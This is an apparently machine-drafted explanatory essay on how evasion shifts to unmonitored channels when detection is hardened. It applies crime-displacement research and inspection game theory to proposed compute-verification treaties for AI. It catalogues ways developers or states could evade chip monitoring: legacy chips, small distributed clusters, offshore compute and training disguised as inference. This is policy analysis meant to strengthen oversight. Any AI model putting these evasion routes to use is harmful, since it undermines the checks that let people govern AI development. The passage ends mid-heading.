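# Displacement of evasion to unmonitored channels after detection is hardened

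## What it means for evasion to move, and why AI verification raises the question

In the study of crime and rule-breaking, displacement is the movement of violations from a method that has become risky to one that remains easy. Three examples are repeated so often that they have become folklore. Card fraud moved online after banks put chips on payment cards, spam moved to social platforms after email providers built better filters, and athletes switched to other drugs after laboratories introduced new tests. People conclude from these stories that strict checking in one place mostly moves the cheating elsewhere. This matters for artificial intelligence because several groups of researchers propose to limit dangerous AI development by tracking the chips it runs on. If the folklore is right, a government that wanted to break such limits would use chips that nobody was tracking.

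### What the detectors check

Older payment cards have a magnetic stripe with a verification code that never changes. A thief who copies the stripe can reuse the code in a shop, as Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*. Cards built to the EMV standard (named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa) have a chip that computes a new code for every purchase, so a copied code won't work the next time. To do this, the chip must exchange data with a payment terminal, according to EMVCo's *EMV Chip Snapshot* (2023), a leaflet from the body that manages the standard. A web shop has no terminal. The buyer types in a number and the merchant never sees the card, which is why Community Banking Connections warned American banks that chips do not protect these payments. The industry uses the term card-not-present fraud for fraud committed with stolen card details online, by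 phone or by mail.

An email filter checks messages that arrive at a mail provider's servers. Early filters blocked senders on a blacklist. Later ones, according to *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, classify each message by its content, its origin, user reports and technical details of how the sending machine uses the mail protocol. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes the big providers' filters as close to perfectly accurate. These filters don't affect a fake account's post on a social network or a text message, because neither passes through a mail server.

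Drug testing is messier. The usual screening of an athlete's urine finds only foreign substances that the laboratory knows to look for, and chemists have made steroids to get past it. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* describes how, in 2002, researchers found norbolethone, a steroid that no company had ever sold, in an athlete's sample. They could identify it only because clinical trials in the 1960s had left a record of its chemical signature. Injected testosterone poses a different problem because it has the same chemical structure as the body's own. Laboratories can compare carbon isotope ratios to tell the two apart, but *Detection of Testosterone Esters in Urine* notes that some black-market preparations have nearly the same ratios as the natural hormone.

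The Athlete Biological Passport, whose blood module dates from December 2008, tracks an athlete's blood values over time and flags suspicious swings, so the laboratory doesn't need to find the drug. *Fighting Doping in Elite Sports* credits it with more than 700 sanctions in about ten years. Athletes can still take doses small enough to keep their values in the normal range, and *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* concludes that the passport seems only to keep doping within a certain limit. This may understate the passport's value. If smaller doses bring smaller advantages, limiting the dose reduces what athletes gain from doping, even if none of them stop.

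### Displacement, and things that look like it

Suppose that on an average day passengers take 100 rides on a city's trains without paying, and 40 on its buses. Unpaid train rides and unpaid bus rides are two *channels*, or distinct ways of committing the same violation. The operator then installs ticket gates at the railway stations. This is *hardening*, which means making detection or prevention in one channel markedly stronger. A year later, passengers take 20 unpaid train rides and 70 unpaid bus rides a day.

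Suppose the city also extended its bus routes that year, and bus travel of every kind grew by a quarter. Unpaid bus rides would then have risen from 40 to about 50 even without the gates. Those ten extra rides are *channel growth*, a rise caused by the channel's own expansion rather than by the hardening. Only the other 20 of the 30 additional rides are *displacement*, violations that occur in another channel only because the first was hardened.

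The *net effect* is the fall in the hardened channel minus whatever was displaced, here 80 minus 20, or 60 rides a day. It should also be calculated in terms of harm. If a train ticket costs $6 and a bus ticket $2, the operator stops losing $480 a day on the trains and loses $40 more on the buses, so displacement cancels a quarter of the gain in rides but only a twelfth of the gain in money. Displaced evasion can also be more harmful than the evasion it replaces. If those 20 passengers had instead started walking into the stations along the tracks, the count would be the same, but the outcome could be worse than before the gates.

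Unpaid rides might also decrease on the trams, where the operator changed nothing, because passengers assume that checks have become stricter everywhere. The folklore leaves out this possibility, called *diffusion of benefits*, in which violations fall in places or channels that were not hardened.

In this example, 50 unpaid bus rides would have happened anyway, but an analyst can't observe that number and has to estimate it, for instance from a similar city that extended its buses but installed no gates. Without such a comparison, a rise in evasion elsewhere is not yet evidence of displacement, and no change elsewhere does not rule displacement out, since evasion there might otherwise have fallen.

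Familiar accounts of displaced fraud often don't separate displacement from growth in the channel itself. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that card-not-present fraud jumped in many countries right after they introduced chip cards, but not in the United States. Online shopping was also growing quickly. The value of remote debit card purchases on the largest US networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, and some extra fraud would have come with that growth under any card technology. Hayashi therefore divides fraud by spending, which removes the most obvious part of the effect of channel growth.

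People who say spam has moved from email to other channels disagree about the cause. Neowin, a technology news site, reported in 2012 an analyst's view that effective filters were diverting tens of billions of messages to social media. In Help Net Security's *Spam moving to social networks and mobile*, a manager at the anti-spam firm Cloudmark said instead that spammers were leaving email because people respond more readily on social networks and phones. That would have attracted spammers with or without filters. Ferrara's dates also fit this explanation, because spam often reached a medium soon after it became popular. It reached instant messaging in 1997, wikis in 2001, product reviews in 2005 and mobile messaging in 2007.

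### What compute verification is

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the model's output fits the data. Each arithmetic operation this takes is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the training run. The similar term FLOPS measures speed in operations per second, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains.

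Large runs need many specialised chips. Computing power is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and an *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100. In realistic use, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a single chip about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. Developers therefore run thousands of chips in parallel.

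These chips are scarce because very few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board argues for checking computing power, or "compute", largely because chips are scarce, inspectors can count them, and a large data centre is hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

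*Compute verification* means checking that AI chips exist where they are declared and are used only as an agreement allows. It has three basic tools:

- A registry is a list of who holds which chips, how many and where.
- An inspection is a visit to a site to count the chips, look for tampering and perhaps install cameras.
- A compute threshold is a number of FLOP at which a rule starts to apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10^26 FLOP as the common trigger for extra scrutiny.

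The threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what people worry about. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes regulators' growing reliance on such thresholds and cites the objection that they may quickly become obsolete.

Like the card chip and the email filter, each tool has a gap. A registry covers only chips that somebody declared or investigators traced, inspectors can visit only sites they have reason to suspect, and a threshold exempts everything beneath it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore divide verification into two tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of chips are what their owners claim. The second, for which displacement is a problem, is checking that no *undeclared compute* exists, meaning AI chips that are unknown to the verifier and could be used for a violation.

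### A worked example: the draft treaty of 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

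Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 trigger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took three times the 10^24 limit to train. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and runs below 10^22 need no approval.

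The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. Countries would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep those chips in declared facilities open to inspection. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. Countries would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

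The choice of 16 follows from how long clusters of different sizes would need. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | Days to 10^24 FLOP (the ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 11,691 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
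| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

The owner of the largest unregistered cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the one for the ban. The draft gives countries 120 days to register everything, but under its own timetable clusters of 16 would be found only in the second year. It is unclear whether inspectors could find them at all.

### The three feared moves

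One concern is *legacy chips*, AI chips that were made before tracking or on-chip verification features existed and can still be used for training. Inspectors can follow new chips from the factory, but the old ones are already scattered. In 2025 nearly all AI chips were legacy chips. Scher and colleagues note that chips at the time had no tracking firmware and that owners could decline to install any. They also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so it would remain even if new chips soon far outnumbered old ones.

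A second fear is that evasion will move to smaller clusters. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification says that monitoring large data centres gives would-be cheats a reason to spread a training run over many small ones. They would do this through *distributed training*, which means training one model across separate sites that exchange updates over ordinary networks.

The remaining concern is that a developer could build or rent computing capacity in an unmonitored country outside the agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names this as a way around checks that depend on knowing where chips are.

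The treaty includes clauses meant to prevent these forms of evasion, though they may not work. It requires countries to track down existing chips, forbids them to break up or rotate clusters to stay under the limit, restricts research on distributed training, and sets a presumption against chip sales to countries outside the coalition.

The distinctions from the train and bus example apply here too. If a ministry was already running a secret cluster of old chips before the treaty, that would be a serious problem but not displacement. Use of hidden channels could also grow without displacement. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them less than three months, and small clusters would become more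 attractive whether or not anyone was monitoring the large ones. As for the net effect, a project that moves from 1,000 registered chips to 16 hidden ones still counts as one violation, but it now needs two years for what took 12 days, and the value of that delay depends on what else happens in the meantime.

### Why the evidence has to come from elsewhere

No AI compute treaty exists yet, so evidence about how evasion moves has to come from fields where people hardened one channel and someone could measure evasion in the others. These cases often closely resemble the AI problem. American card thieves could keep using the magnetic stripe after chips arrived because the new cards still carried one, which is roughly the problem with legacy AI chips. Athletes who take micro-doses stay under a threshold, and Ferrara observes that spam operations can move to countries with looser rules.

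The largest difference is who is cheating. Fraud statistics cover thousands of thieves, many of whom may give up when the easy method stops working. A compute treaty would have to stop a handful of governments or well-funded companies, and its drafters would consider even one successful evasion a catastrophe. The average rate of displacement among petty criminals is therefore weak evidence of what the most determined state would do.

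The evidence starts with theory about when an evader moves and when he gives up, and with experiments on crime. Payment statistics, doping records and spam measurements show what happened in the three familiar stories. Weapons inspections and chip export controls are closer to the AI case. History can't show how much training a hidden set of old or scattered chips could do, so that has to come from engineering estimates.

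## Theory of when an evader moves and when he gives up

A fare dodger who meets a new ticket gate can take the bus, come back when the station is unstaffed, climb the fence, or steal a bicycle instead. The criminologist Thomas Reppetto sorted such responses into five forms in 1976, and Gabor's *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981) lists them as changes of place, time, target, method and type of offence.

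Some writers add a sixth form of displacement, in which new offenders take over from those the police have arrested. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, calls this replacement rather than displacement, because no offender has changed his behaviour to get around an obstacle. It still belongs on the list for AI, because hardening detection can create new offenders. Once inspectors watch the declared data centres, a chip owner who never wanted to train a dangerous model can make money by renting his chips to somebody who does.

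| Form | Example from ordinary crime | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar works in the next neighbourhood | A developer moves chips to a hidden site or a country outside the agreement |
| Time | A thief waits until the patrol has gone | A developer trains before the registration deadline or between inspections |
| Target | A car thief picks older cars without steering locks | A developer uses legacy chips instead of tracked ones |
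| Method | A robber threatens the cashier through the new security screen | A developer splits one training run across many small sites |
| Type of offence | A burglar turns to cheque fraud | A laboratory gives up large runs and does banned research on algorithms |
| New offenders | Another dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A chip owner starts renting to covert projects |

The matches are loose. A legacy chip is a tool rather than a victim, so it fits equally well under method. The table also omits some methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state in control of its own data centres might disguise training as inference, the everyday running of a finished model, without moving any chips.

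Offenders can also combine the forms. Hesseling's review *Displacement* (1994) describes a burglar who changes his neighbourhood, tactics and working hours at once. A project that took old chips to several small sites abroad would similarly make several changes at once. Because displacement can take so many forms, it is hard to rule out. If some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, the increase in each crime is too small to distinguish from its normal variation, even if every burglar has switched.

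### Fixed motives or weighed choices

Much early criminology treated the motive for crime as fixed. Gabor describes a "hydraulic" model in which the offender responds compulsively to biological, psychological, economic or social pressures. If the police block one outlet, the offender turns to another. On this view, ticket gates and burglar alarms can change the pattern of crime but not its volume.

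Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treated crime as the outcome of decisions. Their main concept is "choice-structuring properties", the features that make an offence attractive or feasible for a particular person, such as its payoff, its risks, and the skills and tools it requires. An offender who loses one option will move to another only if it has enough of the properties he cares about. For example, when German police began to fine motorcyclists for riding without helmets, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, became conspicuous. Few thieves seem to have switched to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that neither offered the same thrill, that cars were harder to steal, and that bicycles were less useful for long trips.

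Displacement alone doesn't show which view is right because, as Gabor notes, a calculating offender out to maximise his gains would also move when the odds change. The two views differ on how much displacement to expect. If motives are fixed, nearly all crime should relocate every time, whereas if offenders choose, the amount should depend on what substitutes are available. Guerette says moving should be more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, as addicts and career criminals are, when they know other places and techniques, and when suitable opportunities are nearby. He also warns that much of this theory remains untested.

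Under the rational-choice account, whether an AI developer moves to covert training or gives up depends on its skills and aims. Engineers who can run a thousand chips in one hall don't necessarily know how to train a model over slow links between sixty sites. A company also can't openly sell a model it trained in secret, so covert training is a poor substitute for open training when the developer is commercial. This limit doesn't apply to an army, which doesn't need to sell its model.

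### A payoff model

The choice can be written as a simple equation:

U = B − C − pL

B is the benefit of the violation, C is the money and effort it takes, p is the chance of detection, and L is what the evader loses if detected. The evader picks the channel with the highest U. Stopping gives him U = 0, so he gives up if no channel has a U above zero.

Suppose an evader has a main channel and one substitute, in arbitrary units:

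| Option | B | C | p | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel before hardening | 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 200 | 60 |
| Main channel after hardening | 100 | 20 | 0.60 | 200 | −40 |
| Substitute | 60 | 40 | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |
| Substitute at a higher cost | 60 | 55 | 0.05 | 200 | −5 |

Before the hardening, the evader uses the main channel because the substitute would leave him 50 units worse off. Hardening turns the main channel into a loss, so he moves to the substitute, where his U is 10. If using the substitute lowers his U by 55 rather than 40, he stops evading.

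So hardening detection can have a large net effect even when displacement occurs. An evader who moves obtains a benefit of 60 instead of 100. If the harm to everyone else is proportional to that benefit, it falls by 40% even though the number of violations hasn't changed. The effect is larger across a population in which some evaders stop. If 100 such evaders have costs in the substitute that range evenly from 30 to 70, the half with costs under 50 move and the other half stop. Their total benefit falls from 10,000 to 3,000, a reduction of 70%, even though half of them moved.

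The proportionality is an assumption that can fail in either direction. After London post offices installed security screens, some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns through the screen. Hesseling reports that these attempts were more likely to fail, so the robbers' expected benefit fell. But a gun threat may well frighten a cashier more than the method it replaced.

In the example, the main channel becomes worse for the evader than the substitute once p passes 0.35. Raising p from there to 0.60 has no further effect on him because he has already moved. Raising p in the substitute from 0.05 to just over 0.10 would make him stop evading.

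### Why violations can fall where nobody hardened anything

An evader doesn't know p, so he acts on a guess, and hardening one channel can raise his guess about the others. If the evader in the example came to believe that the probability of detection in the substitute was 0.15 rather than 0.05, he would expect a U of −10 and give up, even though the actual probability had not changed.

Clarke and Weisburd call this diffusion by deterrence. In their clearest case, the operator of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England put live cameras on two buses and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Staff had taken a camera bus around local schools, and the children seem to have believed that most buses were filming them. Similarly, nuisance phone calls in parts of New Jersey fell by about 20% after the introduction of Caller-ID, a device that displays the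 caller's number, although only 1 to 2% of customers had one.

Clarke and Weisburd's other mechanism is discouragement, in which offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort, whatever the risk. On a British housing estate, burglars often broke in for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention scheme removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell throughout the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter in any given home. Other measures ran at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the removal of the meters alone. Clarke and Weisburd collected these cases from studies that had found diffusion without setting out to measure it.

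This might work less well on a government, which has an intelligence service, than on schoolchildren, who can't find out how many buses have cameras. But a state hiding chips would also have more to be unsure about. Baker and colleagues list infrared satellite images, records from suppliers of data centre equipment, and inspections of suspect sites among the ways to find undeclared clusters, and the verifier doesn't have to reveal how well any of them works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes sting operations against researchers who would join covert projects and chip owners who would supply them. A few well-publicised stings could work like the dummy cameras, because any discreet offer of chips might then be a trap.

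### Spreading a fixed inspection budget

No verifier can watch everything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as ready to use now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Game theorists study how to ration inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking that someone obeys a rule they may want to break. The aim is to find a pattern of inspection that makes obedience the better choice.

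Suppose that in the example above a unit of detection takes the same resources in both channels, and the evader can see how the verifier divides those resources. The verifier put 0.60 in the main channel and 0.05 in the substitute, 0.65 in total, and the evader still cheated. Slightly more than 0.40 in the main channel and slightly more than 0.10 in the substitute would have stopped him completely, for a total just over 0.50.

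With a budget of only 0.40, the verifier can't stop the evader but can limit what he gains. An even split of 0.20 per channel leaves him a U of 40 in the main channel, while putting 0.35 there and 0.05 in the other channel leaves him a U of 10 in either. The verifier should harden the most attractive channel until it is no better for the evader than the next one, and then harden both together.

Assuming that detection costs the same in both channels is generous to the verifier in the case of AI. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and one estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide above that size at between 335 and 1,325. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, which doesn't distinguish it from other buildings. Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above that size, before counting any ordinary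 businesses. If detection in the substitute cost five times as much per unit, closing both channels in the example would take 0.90, more than the verifier had. It might then be cheaper to raise the evader's costs, for instance by making old chips hard to buy.

Evaders can also shift in time, and the best inspection schedule is then less obvious. In von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the evader can count the visits as they happen. With one visit in three months, the natural plan is to give each month a one-in-three chance of inspection. If the penalty equals the gain from one successful violation, the evader's best reply is to wait, cheat once after the visit, and comply if no visit has happened by the start of the third month. This earns him, on average, two thirds of that gain.

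Von Stengel's formula instead sets the chances of a visit in the three months at 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector delays the visit more often, so the evader gains less by waiting, and his average gain falls to one half.

The inspector can do better still by publicly committing to those odds, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. If detection leaves both sides worse off than compliance would have, von Stengel shows that the evader will then obey as long as any visits remain. The inspector should therefore publish the odds, keep the dates secret, and avoid being seen to use its last visit.

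### Where the model strains

All of this assumes that penalties are large enough to affect the evader's choice. Suppose a government values success at 1,000 in the main channel and 600 in the substitute, and everything else stays the same. Even if detection is certain, the main channel still yields 1,000 − 20 − 200 = 780, which is more than the substitute could, so no amount of inspection will make the government give up or move.

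Detection can still help if it leads someone to end the project before the government benefits from it. The government then gets B only when it escapes detection, so U becomes (1 − p)B − C − pL. The hardened main channel is now worth 260 and the substitute 520, so the government moves to the substitute, whereas an evader with less at stake would give up. To make the government give up, the verifier would need a detection rate of about 82% in the main channel and 70% in the substitute, compared with 40% and 10% for the ordinary evader.

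Ending a project takes time, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly that time could run out. In the model, two rival countries pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later a country secretly resumes, the faster it can advance. In Gan's example, the time the trailing country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8. The payoffs are assumptions, so I trust the direction of these results more than the dates.

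Where penalties are weak, the remaining way to deter evasion is to reduce B. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable when a country that breaks it can't build a large lead, because defecting then has a lower expected value. Forcing a covert project onto a few slow chips limits that lead even if no one finds the chips.

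The model holds its values fixed, so it leaves out the fact that evaders learn. The evader who stopped when the substitute cost 55 would start again if practice brought the cost down to 45, since U would then be 5. Displacement may therefore appear years after the hardening, when people have stopped looking for it. In AI, the substitute improves even without practice because algorithms keep getting more efficient. Learning also weakens diffusion. Clarke and Weisburd concede that offenders may eventually realise the risk is lower than they thought, as drivers did after some crackdowns on drink-driving. They cite a proposal to rotate real crackdowns at random, which would keep offenders uncertain about the risk for longer.

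The hardest case is harm that comes from a single success. Von Stengel's model allows for a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last completes a bomb and brings by far the largest reward. But the model assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the reward, and it is hard to think of a sanction that would grow that much.

A detection rate just above 40% deters the ordinary evader from using the main channel, but anyone who tries anyway has nearly a 60% chance of getting through. Suppose ten governments could each mount a covert project, and each has a 5% chance of wanting it more than the verifier assumed and trying anyway. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, and raising detection to 90% cuts it to about 5%. The extra detection would waste money against shoplifters once most of them had given up, but here it removes most of the remaining risk, provided that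 the governments can't find a substitute channel where detection is still 5%.

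## Experiments and natural experiments on crime displacement

In theory, the amount of displacement depends on the substitutes an offender has. Measuring it in practice requires counting crimes before and after a hardening, both where the hardening happened and elsewhere. Criminologists have done this for burglary, drug dealing, prostitution and many other offences. Their studies of car theft are the most relevant to AI, because a thief who met a new security device could usually still find an older car without one.

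### How researchers measure displacement

The usual method compares three areas. The police or a local council introduce a measure in the target area. Displaced crime would most likely appear in a neighbouring area, and a control area, far enough away for the measure not to affect it, indicates what would have happened anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a single number that combines the counts from all three, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ):

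WDQ = (N₂/C₂ − N₁/C₁) ÷ (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

T, N and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, neighbouring and control areas, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Dividing by C removes any trend that all three areas share.

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 in the neighbouring area, while the control area stays at 200. The numerator is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The quotient is −0.25, so the rise in the neighbouring area offset a quarter of the fall in the target area. A value between 0 and −1 indicates displacement smaller than the gain, a value below −1 indicates displacement larger than the gain, and a value above 0 indicates diffusion of benefits.

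*Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, part of an American guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, also gives a formula for the net number of crimes prevented. In this example, that is 40 − 10 = 30 burglaries.

Both results depend heavily on the control area. If burglary there had risen or fallen while the other counts stayed the same, the conclusion would be very different:

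| Burglaries in the control area | WDQ | Burglaries prevented overall | Share of the fall that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 200 to 160 | −1.00 | 0 | All of it |
| Stay at 200 | −0.25 | 30 | A quarter |
| Rise from 200 to 240 | 0 | 60 | None |

So the same ten extra burglaries next door can be evidence of complete displacement or of none. A neighbouring area that is too small also leaves out burglars who went further, and one that is too large makes a modest increase hard to distinguish from normal variation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to look at distant places as well when offenders have a reason to go there, for example when a town has a second street prostitution market.

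### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations in 2009, all of them of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 separate tests for movement of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives a breakdown for 572 of them:

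| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Overall, diffusion was as common as displacement, a result people often cite, but only because nearly half the tests were about place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Those tests covered, among other things, the changes of target and method that most resemble a switch to old chips or to many small sites.

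The percentages show how often crime moved but not how much of it, since each test counts the same whether one burglary moved or a hundred. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to compare the amount of displaced crime with the reduction in the target area. Where crime moved to other places, the amount tended to be smaller than that reduction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that the percentages are only a general guide, because many of the evaluations had weak designs and a few gave no data to support their findings.

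Hesseling's earlier review seems to point the other way, with displacement in 33 of 55 studies, though the displacement never cancelled the whole gain. Part of the difference is that Hesseling counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests. A study that found displacement in one test out of five would count as one positive result for Hesseling, but as one positive and four negatives for Guerette and Bowers.

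Reviews of policing are also fairly encouraging. A 2011 meta-analysis by Bowers and colleagues covered 16 police operations in particular places and found that crime in the surrounding streets was, if anything, more likely to fall than to rise. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), by Telep and colleagues, reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered areas larger than a crime hot spot. Twenty of the studies had data that could be combined, and these showed no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

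Most of these evaluators mainly wanted to learn whether a measure worked and checked for displacement as a secondary question. But Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues designed a 2006 study in Jersey City, New Jersey, specifically to look for it. Police cracked down in two areas the researchers had chosen, one known for street drug dealing and the other for prostitution. Researchers made more than 6,000 observations of street activity and interviewed offenders. Crime and disorder fell in the surrounding streets as well. Some offenders said they stayed away from other areas because rivals controlled them, an obstacle that a government moving chips between its own buildings would not face. Two sites are also too few to estimate a general rate of displacement.

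### A trial large enough to detect small effects

The most ambitious trial so far, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 Bogotá agreed to choose at random which of 1,919 troubled street segments would get extra police patrols, better city services, or both. For eight months, 756 segments received 77 minutes of patrols a day on top of the usual 92. The city also improved services such as lighting and clean-up on 201 segments, including some with extra patrols. The researchers then compared crime on untreated streets at different distances from the treated ones.

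Blattman and colleagues' best estimate was that the measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while crime in the city as a whole rose by about 800, or 2%. This implies some 900 additional crimes on nearby streets. It seems unlikely that preventing one crime would cause nine others, and the margin of error for the citywide change includes zero, so these estimates are not very reliable. There is stronger evidence that the programme achieved very little overall. In the published version (2021), they rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2%.

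The one encouraging result came from the 75 segments that received both patrols and better services, where reported crime fell by 46%, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the published trial. However, the 2019 version reports that these streets happened to have more crime to begin with and that other estimation methods did not confirm the effect.

Bogotá also gives a reason to doubt the earlier reviews. An extra 900 crimes spread over the nearly 78,000 other streets within 250 metres of the experimental ones would amount to one for every 86 streets in eight months. The typical study of hot-spot policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some evaluators check only a block or two around them. A study of that size could easily miss so small an increase, even if the extra crimes added up to enough to cancel the whole reduction at the hot spots.

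The effect also depended on the type of crime. Blattman and colleagues estimate that the measures increased property crime by 990 cases and reduced violent crime by 177. Neither estimate is precise, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol still wants the money and goes elsewhere, whereas someone about to start a fight may calm down. They cite similar results for other offenders with lasting motives. Mexican drug traffickers moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased, and drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid checkpoints. A secret AI project takes months of planning, so it is more like trafficking than a fight.

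Despite its size, the trial couldn't detect thieves who left Bogotá, and police records would probably not show that a pickpocket had taken up online fraud. The reviews have similar limits, and only 49 of their tests concerned a change of method. Studies of car theft can detect some of these shifts, because national registries record which cars thieves take and where.

### Steering locks on new cars and on all cars

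A steering column lock prevents anyone without the key from steering a parked car. West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and manufacturers chose the steering lock. Owners of vehicles already on the road had until the end of June 1962 to add one. The British government instead made a voluntary agreement with manufacturers that covered only new cars and took full effect in 1971. Comparing the two policies shows the difference between protecting every car at once and waiting for new cars to replace old ones. This is a natural experiment because no researcher set up the comparison.

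Mayhew, Clarke and Hough (1980), in *Steering Column Locks and Car Theft*, studied the British case using thefts in London's police district. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, compares the British results with those from West Germany and the United States. New cars made up 20.9% of the stolen vehicles in the British sample in 1969, before the locks, and 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, the risk of theft for older cars nearly doubled. Vehicle thefts nationwide rose by 42%.

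Some of that increase may have come from a general rise in car crime, but such a rise would have affected new cars too. The sharp drop in new cars' share suggests that thieves were avoiding them. Thieves had plenty of alternatives, since only 37% of London's cars had locks in 1973.

In West Germany, thefts of all motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. An earlier figure, a 63% fall in car thefts, was wrong because, as Webb explains, only the 1960 count included motorcycles. The immediate effect on cars alone is therefore unknown, although the theft rate for vehicles with four or more wheels kept falling well into the 1970s.

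German thieves could still steal mopeds and motorcycles instead. The rule exempted mopeds with a top speed below 25 kilometres an hour, and even a locked motorcycle was fairly easy to wheel or carry away. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles outnumbered car thefts by 1973 and reached 70% of all vehicle thefts in 1980. Webb sees this as evidence of displacement. If so, the shift probably reduced harm, since most mopeds are worth much less than a car.

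The contrast between the countries supports the idea that full coverage works better, but the German rule may have been more effective partly because German locks were better. They had to pass a central test, whereas Britain had no central testing, and London traffic police reported in 1971 that they could overcome many British locks.

Britain's gap closed as drivers scrapped their old cars. Researchers expected 81% of London's cars to have locks by 1980, and from about that year the national theft rate levelled off, rising only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles over the following decade. Thefts of property from inside vehicles doubled in the same period. Webb is reluctant to attribute all of that increase to displacement, because car stereos had become common and victims were reporting a larger share of these thefts.

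### Immobilisers and the shrinking stock of old cars

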